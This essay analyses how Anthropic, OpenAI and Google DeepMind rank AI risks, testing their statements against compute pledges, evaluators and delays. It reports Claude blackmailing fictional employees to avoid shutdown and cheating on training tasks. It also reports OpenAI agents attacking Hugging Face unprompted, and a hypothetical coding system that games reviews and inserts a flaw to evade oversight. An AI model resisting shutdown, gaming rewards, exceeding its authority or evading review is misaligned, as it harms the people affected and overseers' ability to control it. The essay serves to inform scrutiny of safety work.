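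- **Societal impacts** research studies how people use AI and what it does to the economy and society.

The first five all concern whether an AI system behaves as its developers intend, so the portfolio heavily favours misalignment over disruption. Some of this work also improves the product. Anthropic acknowledged that such training methods are often "economically valuable" and defended them as the foundation for later safety work. Interpretability had less obvious commercial value in 2023, so investing in it is better evidence that the company took misalignment seriously.

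The essay also reports that Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company began to deploy Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. The delay fits Anthropic's stated wish not to speed up progress in AI, and the company probably lost some early customers because of it.

### Amodei's essays on benefits, dangers and pace

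In October 2024, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* described what AI might achieve if everything went well. He said he usually talks about risks because people can still change their size, whereas market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway. He added that company leaders who dwell on benefits can sound like propagandists or prophets, and that talk of radical futures can remind readers of science fiction. But he thought people needed something to hope for as well as something to fear. The essay covers five areas in which AI could help: physical health, mental health, economic development, peace and governance, and work and meaning.

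If Amodei concentrates on risks because people can do something about them, the amount of space he gives a danger in his other essays may reflect how preventable he thinks it is as well as how likely.

Amodei returned to the dangers of AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026. Axios received the essay before publication (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026), which suggests he wanted readers in politics and business as well as AI research. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

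Amodei asks readers to imagine that they advise a major state on national security. Around 2027 a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appears, with 50 million inhabitants who are all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He would worry about five things:

1. The country might have hostile aims of its own, which he calls autonomy risks.
2. Terrorists or lone attackers might use it to cause destruction.
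3. A dictator or a company might use it to seize power.
4. Even a peaceful country might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth.
5. The speed of change might destabilise society in indirect ways.

Amodei takes a middle position on autonomy. He thinks a strange personality or belief could lead a powerful system to behave destructively for a long time. But he disputes the pessimists' argument that a system trained on many different tasks will learn to seek power in general because power helps with almost any goal. He says this argument assumes a system that single-mindedly pursues one goal, while Anthropic's researchers have found that models are messier than that because they absorb a wide range of humanlike personalities from their training data.

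Amodei supports this with Anthropic's own experiments. When researchers told Claude it would be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. In another experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated, and then began to behave destructively in other ways. Amodei thinks this happened because the model had come to see itself as a "bad person". The destructive behaviour stopped when researchers told Claude that cheating was welcome because it helped them understand the training tasks.

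thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei caricatured people more worried than he is, whom he accuses of "doomerism", and discouraged them from calling for costly measures. The middle position is also convenient for Anthropic, since it makes the danger serious enough to need a safety-focused developer but not serious enough to stop development. That does not show that Amodei is insincere, but it makes his moderation weaker evidence of what he believes.

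By 12 September 2026, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to help build its successors, which could make it advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The second was that in July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same misalignment could take over the entire internet.

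Amodei thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous systems. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he argued, an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), evaluators at Anthropic could publish their findings without its editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable.
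2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei wanted the US government to grant a waiver from competition law so that rivals could discuss such limits.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also wanted to keep advanced chips from China, so that a slowdown would not let it overtake the United States.

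The only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was to let embedded evaluators observe it, as Infobae noted. In an earlier statement that Lawfare quotes, the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Neither that statement nor the September essay committed Anthropic to slowing down alone.

### How the list of dangers changed

The table compares the three essays that list dangers and omits *Machines of Loving Grace*, which lists benefits. For the 2023 and September 2026 essays, the word counts cover the passages that introduce each danger. For *The Adolescence of Technology*, they cover whole sections, including remedies, and are estimated at six characters per word. That essay's figure for economic disruption is a minimum because it excludes most of the remedies. Because the methods differ, the figures are comparable only within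 a column.

| Danger | *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) | *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) | *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment or loss of control | First, 95 words | First, about 4,500 words | First, about 290 words |
| Misuse for destruction | Mentioned only in the optimistic scenario | Second, about 3,200 words | Second, 7 words |
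| Seizure of power by people | Part of "disruption" | Third, about 3,500 words | Not listed |
| Economic disruption | Second, 54 words, including shifts in power | Fourth, at least 2,300 words | Third, 3 words |
| Indirect effects | Not listed | Fifth, not counted | Not listed |

Misalignment comes first in every essay, but Anthropic's reasons for worrying about it changed. In 2023 the company said that existing systems posed no imminent concern. In January 2026 Amodei cited misbehaviour in experiments, and in September he cited an attack on a real company. New evidence best explains this growing urgency, because each later essay relies on events that happened after the previous one was published.

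The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that David Sacks was among those who questioned Amodei's motives for the September essay. The essay could easily have hurt the coming share sale, which weakens the commercial explanation that it was publicity for the sale. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* describes speculation that Anthropic's banks might lower the valuation or postpone the listing. The sale went ahead and broke records, but Amodei could not have been sure of that in September.

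Commercial interest explains the form of the proposal, a limit on every company, better than its timing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition. Such a limit would probably help the leading company stay ahead. Amodei wrote that coordination would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His support for the limit is therefore weaker evidence of his beliefs about risk than a unilateral slowdown would have been.

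**Seizure of power by people** grew from a few words about "power structures" in 2023 to one of the longest sections of Amodei's January 2026 essay. Amodei listed it after destruction by individuals and small groups, but wrote that it probably deserved substantially more concern. He ranked the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest threat, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies.

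Some of the evidence was new, such as the use of drones in Ukraine, but a new audience probably explains more of the change, since Amodei addressed readers as if they were national security advisers. His remedies also favour Anthropic. He wants to stop chip sales to China, which would hold back Chinese competitors, and to supply AI to democracies' military and intelligence services, as Anthropic does. Anthropic has since made a similar case in a paper about AI leadership in 2028, warning that Chinese companies could overtake American ones and help authoritarian governments automate repression.

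Other parts of Amodei's argument suit Anthropic less well, so commercial interest does not explain the whole section. Restricting chip sales would cost Nvidia business, and Nvidia has invested in Anthropic. Amodei also opposes domestic mass surveillance by democratic governments, which are potential customers, and warns that AI companies could "brainwash" their users.

**Economic disruption** also received more attention in January 2026 than in 2023. Amodei repeated his 2025 prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He argued that workers displaced by earlier inventions could move to new kinds of work, but AI may learn the new jobs as well. He also argued that people might not keep their jobs even if they had a comparative advantage in some work, as economists might say they would. If AI were thousands of times more productive than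 people, he wrote, even tiny transaction costs could make it not worth trading with them.

Marketing explains this emphasis better than it explains the others. An employer who reads that AI can do entry-level office work has a reason to buy it, whereas reading that Claude might blackmail someone gives few customers a reason to buy it. But there was new evidence here too, because AI models had gone from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers, including some at Anthropic. The September essay barely mentions this danger, but that is weak evidence about whether Amodei still believed in it, because the essay was about why companies should slow down to work on alignment.

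### Anthropic's own incentives

Matuschak objected that the 2023 essay ignored Anthropic's incentives and did not explain why other companies would copy Anthropic's safety work. He also thought it overlooked "bad people doing bad things", which worried him more at the time than misaligned AI. He was nearly right, since the essay mentions deliberate misuse only in passing. By January 2026, two of Amodei's five categories of risk were forms of misuse.

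Matuschak's notes also quote Oliver of Lightcone, who said that Anthropic's plan depended on trusting its leaders to behave better than their rivals once AI became dangerous. He said he could judge the character of Anthropic's leaders only marginally better than he could judge that of the leaders of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Without trust in its leaders, he saw Anthropic as just another competitor in an arms race.

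Anthropic usually argues that someone will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better to have developers who care about safety among the leaders. The company calls this a "calculated bet" in a statement quoted by Lawfare. Amodei wrote more about AI companies' incentives in his later essays. In January 2026 he wrote that ordinary corporate governance was unlikely to be good enough for these companies, and in September he warned of a commercial "race to the bottom". According to Quartz, he also described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap". Quartz's writer thought the January essay read partly as a "positioning statement".

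Amodei (2026) gave his fullest answer in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He says Anthropic can start a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits have mentioned it.

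Amodei admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi considers this a poor trade because Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence, while its own safety practices remain "woefully inadequate". Recruits might praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what attracts staff.

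The embedded evaluators are a better answer to Matuschak, because they reduce the need to trust Anthropic's leaders. A company that did not follow its own safety practices would have good reason to keep such evaluators out. Altman promised the same for OpenAI on the day the essay appeared. This made Anthropic's commitment less distinctive, but it is also some evidence that companies copy each other's safety practices.

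### Thresholds, resources and sacrifices

Anthropic's record of acting on the dangers its essays rank is clearest on biological weapons. Amodei writes that tests in mid-2025 suggested AI might already double or triple an attacker's chance of success in several relevant areas. Anthropic therefore released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards under its Responsible Scaling Policy. These include classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous answers. For some models, classifiers make up nearly 5% of the total running cost. They may also protect Anthropic from lawsuits and scandal, but most customers gain little from them, so the continuing expense is fairly good evidence that the company takes the danger seriously.

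Anthropic has researched misalignment since its early years, and in 2026 it also began delaying some of its work on new models. It postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and protect the model from theft, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. It also said that after training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable.

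Amodei sets no comparable threshold for the other two dangers. His first proposal for dealing with economic disruption is to collect better data on job losses. On the seizure of power, Anthropic has given up some business by refusing to sell to companies based in China. Amodei cited this refusal in a reply to Nathan Calvin, who had criticised the company over a leaked draft bill and pointed to $500 billion of computing deals and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei also cited a dispute with the US Department of War and the decision to delay Mythos, one of Anthropic's most powerful models. thezvi agreed that Amodei's examples were costly, but thought that other considerations had left Anthropic little choice in several of them.

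The Mythos delay may have been the largest sacrifice. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held the model back from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The six-week training delay is harder to assess because, as Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic is the only source for both the original and new start dates. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the training delay made the news, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Amodei says that embedded evaluators have since begun working with Anthropic. With employee-like access, they could check whether the company had really planned to start training in November.

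## OpenAI's Superalignment plan and what replaced it

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI set itself a deadline for solving one problem, whereas Anthropic spread its research that year over several scenarios. OpenAI also put a number on the computing power it promised, which outsiders could try to check.

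### The warning and the plan

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI warned that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". OpenAI also admitted that it had no way to steer or control such a system, or to prevent it from "going rogue".

OpenAI's admission that it did not know how to control what it might build is better evidence of its beliefs than its warning about the danger, which could also serve as marketing. The admission would reassure few customers or regulators. But the announcement also advertised jobs, and a grave, unsolved problem would attract the researchers OpenAI wanted to hire, so the company had a practical reason to stress both the danger and the lack of a solution.

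OpenAI expected reinforcement learning from human feedback to fail for superintelligence, because people cannot reliably judge the work of a system much smarter than they are. It proposed building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that could study how to align AI. OpenAI would then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up this research and align more capable systems step by step.

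Building the first automated researcher would take three steps:

1. **Develop a scalable training method.** AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems on tasks that people find hard to judge. The team would also study how models apply what they learn from supervised tasks to tasks that nobody can supervise.
2. **Validate the resulting model.** Automated tools would search for problematic behaviour and for problems in the model's internal workings.
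3. **Stress test the whole process.** Researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and confirm that their techniques caught the worst kinds of misalignment.

The plan works only if people can trust the first automated researcher, because a misaligned one could corrupt every system it helped to align. Aiming for human-level ability makes it easier to establish that trust, since people have a better chance of checking work they could have done themselves. But OpenAI conceded in a footnote that future models might learn to detect supervision during training and undermine it.

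OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems. To succeed, it would have to convince machine learning and safety researchers, with evidence and arguments, that it had solved them. It said it might fail but was optimistic.

### How much computing power OpenAI promised

OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (compute is computing power, which comes mainly from specialised chips). Leike called the 20% "not a small amount" at the time, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

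OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing capacity it had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, so the pledge did not grow with any capacity it acquired later. As a hypothetical example, suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and doubled its capacity every year. By July 2027 it would have 1,600 units, and the 20 it had pledged would be 1.25% of the total.

The Decoder correctly described the pledge as a share of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. Others credited OpenAI with a bigger promise than it had made. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wrote in its newsletter that the new team had "20% of OpenAI's compute", and the South China Morning Post left out the words "to date".

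The schedule was also unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and nearly all of the promised computing power in the fourth. A late surge would have made some sense, because the plan needed the most computing power once an automated researcher existed. But it would also have been nearly impossible to show before July 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise.

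### The team's work and its end

In December 2023 the team published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper on the first of its three steps. To imitate people supervising a smarter system, the researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. With an adjustment to the training method, GPT-4 performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was better than the weaker model but below GPT-4's full ability. According to Kahn's source, a lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

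About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI reviewed its computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity between reviews. The company's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals. Others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

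These sources were anonymous, and most research teams want more computing power than they get. But the sources agreed on the main point, and Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman and then rehired him after a staff revolt. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal. He later said he regretted his part, but he never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to get it computing power. Another source said the team had struggled from the start. If so, OpenAI's leaders may never have intended to provide all the computing power they had pledged. If the trouble instead began in November, they may have made the pledge sincerely and then stopped supporting a team whose leader had lost a power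 struggle.

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024. He called OpenAI's progress "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident that it would build safe and beneficial AGI (Fortune, 2024). Leike resigned the same week. He had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities, and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people.

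Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and agreed that the company had to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes. As Kahn describes their reply, they wanted to put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe.

Two months later, on 22 July, five US senators sent OpenAI a letter, published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024), asking whether it would honour its commitment to spend 20% of its computing resources on safety research. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company was upholding the commitment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He also wrote that the commitment had always covered safety work throughout the company. Altman likewise described it as a promise to support safety efforts "across the entire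 company", in a post that NDTV reproduced.

The original wording partly supports them. OpenAI had called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many other teams to contribute. But it had promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, and had described work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate. If product safety work counts towards the 20%, OpenAI can meet the pledge partly with spending that its business needs anyway. Bloomberg did not report how much computing power OpenAI had provided so far.

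### Exit agreements and the silence of former staff

In the week that Leike resigned, the news site Vox revealed the terms OpenAI set for departing employees. They had to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the agreement secret, according to IT Brew's (2024) summary of the report. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, would lose all their vested equity, the stake in OpenAI they had already earned.

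Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his statement that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then obtained documents containing such provisions, signed by Altman and other executives, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. His signature makes his explanation harder to accept, though it does not prove that he read the clause.

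On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company was "incredibly sorry" for not changing the language sooner, as NBC Los Angeles reported. The company released most former employees from the non-disparagement terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI later told the senators that it would enforce such terms only where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

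The agreements make the earlier silence of former staff much less informative. Suppose that, without such an agreement, 40% of worried leavers and 95% of unworried ones would say nothing. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a particular leaver was worried should lower that to about 30% on hearing nothing. If the threat of losing equity raised the two figures to 90% and 98%, the estimate should fall only to about 48%. (These numbers are again invented.)

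Praise from departing employees is weaker evidence for the same reason. Sutskever's parting statement may have been sincere, but anyone with vested equity had a reason to sound positive. Leike's criticism deserves more weight because he published it before OpenAI lifted the threat, when speaking out could still have cost him money.

In June a group of current and former employees published an open letter about OpenAI. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman, quoting the signatories as having "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" and asking about the exit agreements.

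The public allegations contained few specifics, and Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the agreements might explain why. By June that explanation was weaker, because OpenAI had already released most former staff from the non-disparagement terms, but people could still fear a lawsuit over confidential information.

### The 2025 statement

OpenAI set out its general approach again in 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It divided the failures it saw in AI systems into three categories:

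- **Human misuse** covers uses of AI that violate laws or democratic values. It ranges from scams to censorship, surveillance and propaganda, so it includes some acts by governments that break no law of their own. It also covers harm by malicious actors "at a new scale".
- **Misaligned AI** covers behaviour that conflicts with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. An AI system might cause unintended harm while acting for its user, influence people to do things they otherwise would not, or undermine human control.
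- **Societal disruption** covers the effects of rapid change, such as social tension, inequality and shifts in values. OpenAI also worried that authoritarian countries could pull ahead of democracies if they made better use of AGI.

OpenAI said it had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment, when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, developers should practice for AGI by treating current systems with more caution than their abilities seem to justify. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it initially withheld its GPT-2 model for fear of malicious use. By 2025, it saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

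OpenAI's case for releasing models follows from its view that AI will improve gradually. If each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, developers can learn from how people use and misuse the current one and apply those lessons to the next. Society also gets time to adapt. OpenAI concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", although it said some future models might be too risky to release widely.

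The argument holds only if dangers grow as smoothly as abilities do, and OpenAI's own 2023 reasoning gives reason to doubt that. A model only slightly more capable than the last could be the first whose work people can't check, or the first that can tell when people are watching. Lessons from earlier models might then fail when developers most needed them. In 2025 OpenAI partly accepted this, writing that such lessons were "useful but not definitive" for future systems.

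The two statements differ most in how specific they are:

| | July 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | Human disempowerment or extinction | "Irrecoverable loss of human thriving" |
| Prospects for aligning superintelligence | No solution yet, and current techniques will not scale | More intelligent AI can help, but this is "not yet proven" |
| Main approach | Build an automated alignment researcher | Release models in stages and learn from them |
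| Deadline | Four years | None |
| Computing power | 20% of the amount secured by July 2023 | No amount given |

OpenAI kept much of its 2023 description of the threat. It still wrote that AI could escape human control, that developers need methods that work on systems smarter than people, and that they should not assume current training will produce aligned AI. It also kept the idea of using AI to supervise AI. But it no longer mentioned extinction or said outright that it had no solution.

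Critics gave OpenAI credit for publishing its reasoning. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi thought the document was mostly very good given its assumptions, but strongly disagreed with several of them. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, objected to both the strategy and how OpenAI communicated it. In MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, the researcher argued that companies racing to build superintelligence should take a much larger part in the debate over whether it will kill everyone.

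### Belief, staff or business

OpenAI attributes the difference to a change of belief. Some new evidence supported such a change, since AI had become steadily more useful and OpenAI had used the reasoning abilities of its o1 model to improve that model's alignment. But OpenAI earns money by releasing models, so it had a reason to publish the new belief whether or not its leaders held it. The statement alone is therefore weak evidence that they had changed their minds.

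The timing also suggests that OpenAI did not simply change its beliefs. It was already releasing products to the public when it warned of extinction, having released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than seven months before it announced the Superalignment team. In the week the team ended, Altman and Brockman argued for testing current models. In 2025, OpenAI cited the ChatGPT release as an example of learning from deployment.

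Staff changes better explain the milder language. Leike and Sutskever wrote the 2023 announcement, and both had left by 2025. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left. Those who left included John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, and Collin Burns, the lead author of the December 2023 paper. OpenAI's public position could therefore have changed without anyone there changing their mind.

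Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked with OpenAI's safety researchers, found the people he met there "dead serious" about getting AI right, though he admitted that he had mostly met people concerned with safety. In *Openness on OpenAI*, he also thought it fair to ask whether good intentions could survive bad incentives. His impression is evidence that the people who wrote the 2023 warning were sincere, but it is weaker evidence about the executives who controlled the computing budget.

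OpenAI's commercial interests best explain why it refused the team's requests for chips. Chips that the team used were unavailable for training or running products, and Leike blamed the company's focus on products. Lawfare considered other explanations for the team's end, including that OpenAI had solved the problem or come to doubt the danger, but thought the best explanation seemed to be that the company no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. However, Altman and Brockman may have thought the danger was real and still preferred a different kind of research. The refusals therefore show more about their priorities than about how likely they considered a catastrophe.

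No single team took over Superalignment's role. *Hello World*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, describes safety and alignment as "the shared work of many teams". OpenAI created a "mission alignment" team in September 2024 but later disbanded it and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. That team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission, so disbanding it reveals little about technical research on superintelligence.

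OpenAI kept the goal of building an automated researcher after the Superalignment team ended. In October 2025 Altman announced that the company aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after the original Superalignment deadline. The 2023 version was supposed to study alignment, whereas the new one is meant for AI research in general. Such a system could speed up safety work, but it could also help OpenAI build better products sooner. OpenAI thus turned the most commercially valuable part of the 2023 plan into a company-wide goal, as one would expect if its motives were commercial.

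### What the compute pledge adds to the five questions

OpenAI named misaligned superintelligence as a risk in both its 2023 and 2025 statements, but how it ranked that risk against others is harder to interpret. In 2023 it called superintelligence alignment one of the most important unsolved technical problems of the time, but the people who wrote that statement led the team that would receive the staff and computing power, so they had a stake in ranking the problem highly. In 2025 OpenAI listed misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption, in that order, without saying which worried it most.

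Neither statement set a capability threshold for superintelligence. The closest equivalent is the Preparedness Framework's thresholds for AI self-improvement, which an automated AI researcher could plausibly reach.

The pledge bears most directly on **resources**. Its percentage, starting date and deadline made it far easier to check than a promise to take safety seriously. But OpenAI did not say how much computing power it had secured by July 2023, how it would spread the 20% over four years or which work would count. Outsiders learned about the shortfall only because current and former employees talked to a reporter, some at the risk of losing their jobs or equity. OpenAI could still show whether it kept the pledge by publishing those figures when the four years end in July 2027.

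Computing power would also have been the main **sacrifice**, since OpenAI could otherwise have used it for products. According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI published the warning and then refused to provide much of the computing power. That is stronger evidence that the work was a low priority than an ordinary failure to make a sacrifice, because OpenAI had chosen the amount itself and called the work critical to its mission.

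## Google DeepMind's 2025 division of risk into four areas

Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) on 2 April 2025. The paper defines four kinds of danger, lists its assumptions about AI progress and explains why it addresses only two of the four. It gives far more detailed reasoning than OpenAI's 2023 plan but, unlike that plan, includes no deadline or promised amount of computing power. Its 30 authors include Shane Legg, the co-founder who leads the company's AGI Safety Council.

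The plan covers only severe harm, meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". A fatal self-driving car crash does not count, because cars with human drivers also crash regularly. Human extinction does count, and the authors leave it to society to decide where the line falls between these two cases. For most risks, they recommend releasing a technology in stages and fixing problems as they appear. For severe harm, they want to act before there is clear evidence, although they admit that these precautions may prove unnecessary or even counterproductive.

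### Who intends the harm and who knows of it

Shah and colleagues sort AI dangers by who, if anyone, means to do harm, whereas many lists sort them by subject, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. They focus on intent because it affects which defences will work. A developer can close a malicious customer's account, for example, but that will not help if the AI system itself is the adversary.

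Suppose an AI agent orders medicines for a group of hospitals, and the hospitals run out of insulin. Changing one fact at a time moves this invented event through all four areas:

| Area | Deciding fact | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user intends harm that the developer does not want | An extortionist with a stolen password tells the agent to cancel the insulin orders |
| Misalignment | No person intends the harm, but the system knows that it is acting against the developer's intent | Nobody tells the agent to cancel. It does so because its training rewarded low storage costs, although it can tell that patients will go without |
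| Mistake | The system does not know that harm will follow | The agent cancels because its records show a full store. A nurse reported by telephone that the stock had spoiled, and nobody entered it in the records |
| Structural risk | No single person, organisation or system is at fault | The records are correct and the agent orders sensibly. But every hospital's agent has bought from the cheapest supplier for years, its competitors have closed, and its only factory breaks down |

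A structural risk must also develop slowly enough that people could in principle have counteracted it, whereas a mistake involves only a short sequence of outputs.

The areas can overlap. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, which would be both misalignment and misuse. Loss of control falls into three of the four areas. It is misuse if a person deliberately sets an AI system loose, misalignment if the system escapes control against everyone's wishes, and a structural risk if society gradually hands over its decisions to AI.

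Misuse and misalignment are both defined as harms that go against the developer's intent, so a harm the developer intended would fit neither definition. Amodei warned in January 2026 that an AI company might use its own models to seize power. The company's defences against malicious customers would not help in that case. Shah and colleagues do mention, under misuse, that AI could concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls it. They also say that the four areas do not cover every danger.

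### What an AI system knows

Shah and colleagues separate misalignment from mistakes by what an AI system "knows", which they define by looking at the reasons for a harmful output. An *intrinsic* reason lies in the system or its training, and the system could in principle predict it, while an *extrinsic* reason lies in the outside world. If the harm has an intrinsic reason that the designers would not endorse, the system is misaligned. If an AI system jokes about death with someone at a funeral, and nobody has told it about the funeral, the reason is extrinsic and the joke is a mistake.

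It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect the reason, even if the system cannot state it. This makes misalignment a very broad category. It includes a lending system that rejects applicants because they belong to a minority group, and a trading system whose training has led it to "honestly believe" that its insider trading is legitimate. The narrower, goal-based definition that Dragan and colleagues used in the company's announcement might exclude the lending system. A statement that Google DeepMind is worried about misalignment may therefore cover different systems depending on which definition applies.

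The definition is also hard to apply after an accident. In the insulin example, misalignment and a mistake look the same from outside, so investigators would have to find out what information the agent had and how it used it. Shah and colleagues describe research into models' inner workings as "still quite nascent". The developer would hold most of the evidence and might prefer to call the event a mistake, because a mistake suggests missing information while misalignment suggests faulty training. Investigators of real incidents, such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, face the same difficulty.

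Shah and colleagues say the form of misalignment they are "most concerned about" is *deceptive alignment*, in which a system pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers do not want, and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. Their example is a coding system that earns a reward whenever its developers accept one of its changes. It learns to get changes accepted rather than to write good code. Once the developers trust it and check it less, it inserts a flaw that lets it release code without their review.

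Deceptive alignment requires three things, and the authors estimate how likely each is:

- **Planning.** The system must be able to plan towards a goal while it is running. They think this is very likely as AI improves.
- **Specification gaming.** Training must reward behaviour that the developers did not want. They call this very common and hard to avoid.
- **Goal misgeneralisation.** The system must learn an unwanted long-term goal that happened to fit its training. They rate this between very unlikely and plausible, because they have seen systems learn unintended goals but not long-term ones.

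The danger that most worries the authors therefore depends on a step they are unsure will happen. Rohin Shah, the lead author and Google DeepMind's head of AGI safety and alignment, later gave his own view in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He thought catastrophic misalignment was plausible enough to justify his work, but he did not expect it by default. He said developers train AI on tasks that last a month at most, so a system is more likely to learn to cheat for a quick reward than to plan a takeover. The good behaviour of current models did not reassure him much, because they are not yet capable enough to pose the problems he fears.

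Shah stressed that he was not speaking for Google. As the head of a safety team, he has a reason to sound more alarmed than he did, though his employer may prefer him to sound calm. His comments suggest that he focuses on misalignment more because of how bad it could be than because he thinks it is likely.

### The assumptions behind the plan

The plan for misuse is to test models for dangerous capabilities and then restrict who can use those capabilities. To address misalignment, the developer first tries to train a model that does what people intend. It then treats the model as an untrusted insider, monitoring it and limiting its access in case the training has failed.

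The training depends on what Shah and colleagues call *amplified oversight*, in which AI systems help people judge work that is too difficult to check alone. For example, a human judge could have two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers. The developer would also look for situations in which a model behaves badly and train it on those.

The authors make five assumptions about how AI will develop:

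| Assumption | What rests on it | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps improving through the current approach, which uses learning and search with more computing power and data | Oversight and training methods that suit today's kind of model | If progress stalls, severe harm becomes less likely. If another approach takes over, the authors would have to rethink the plan |
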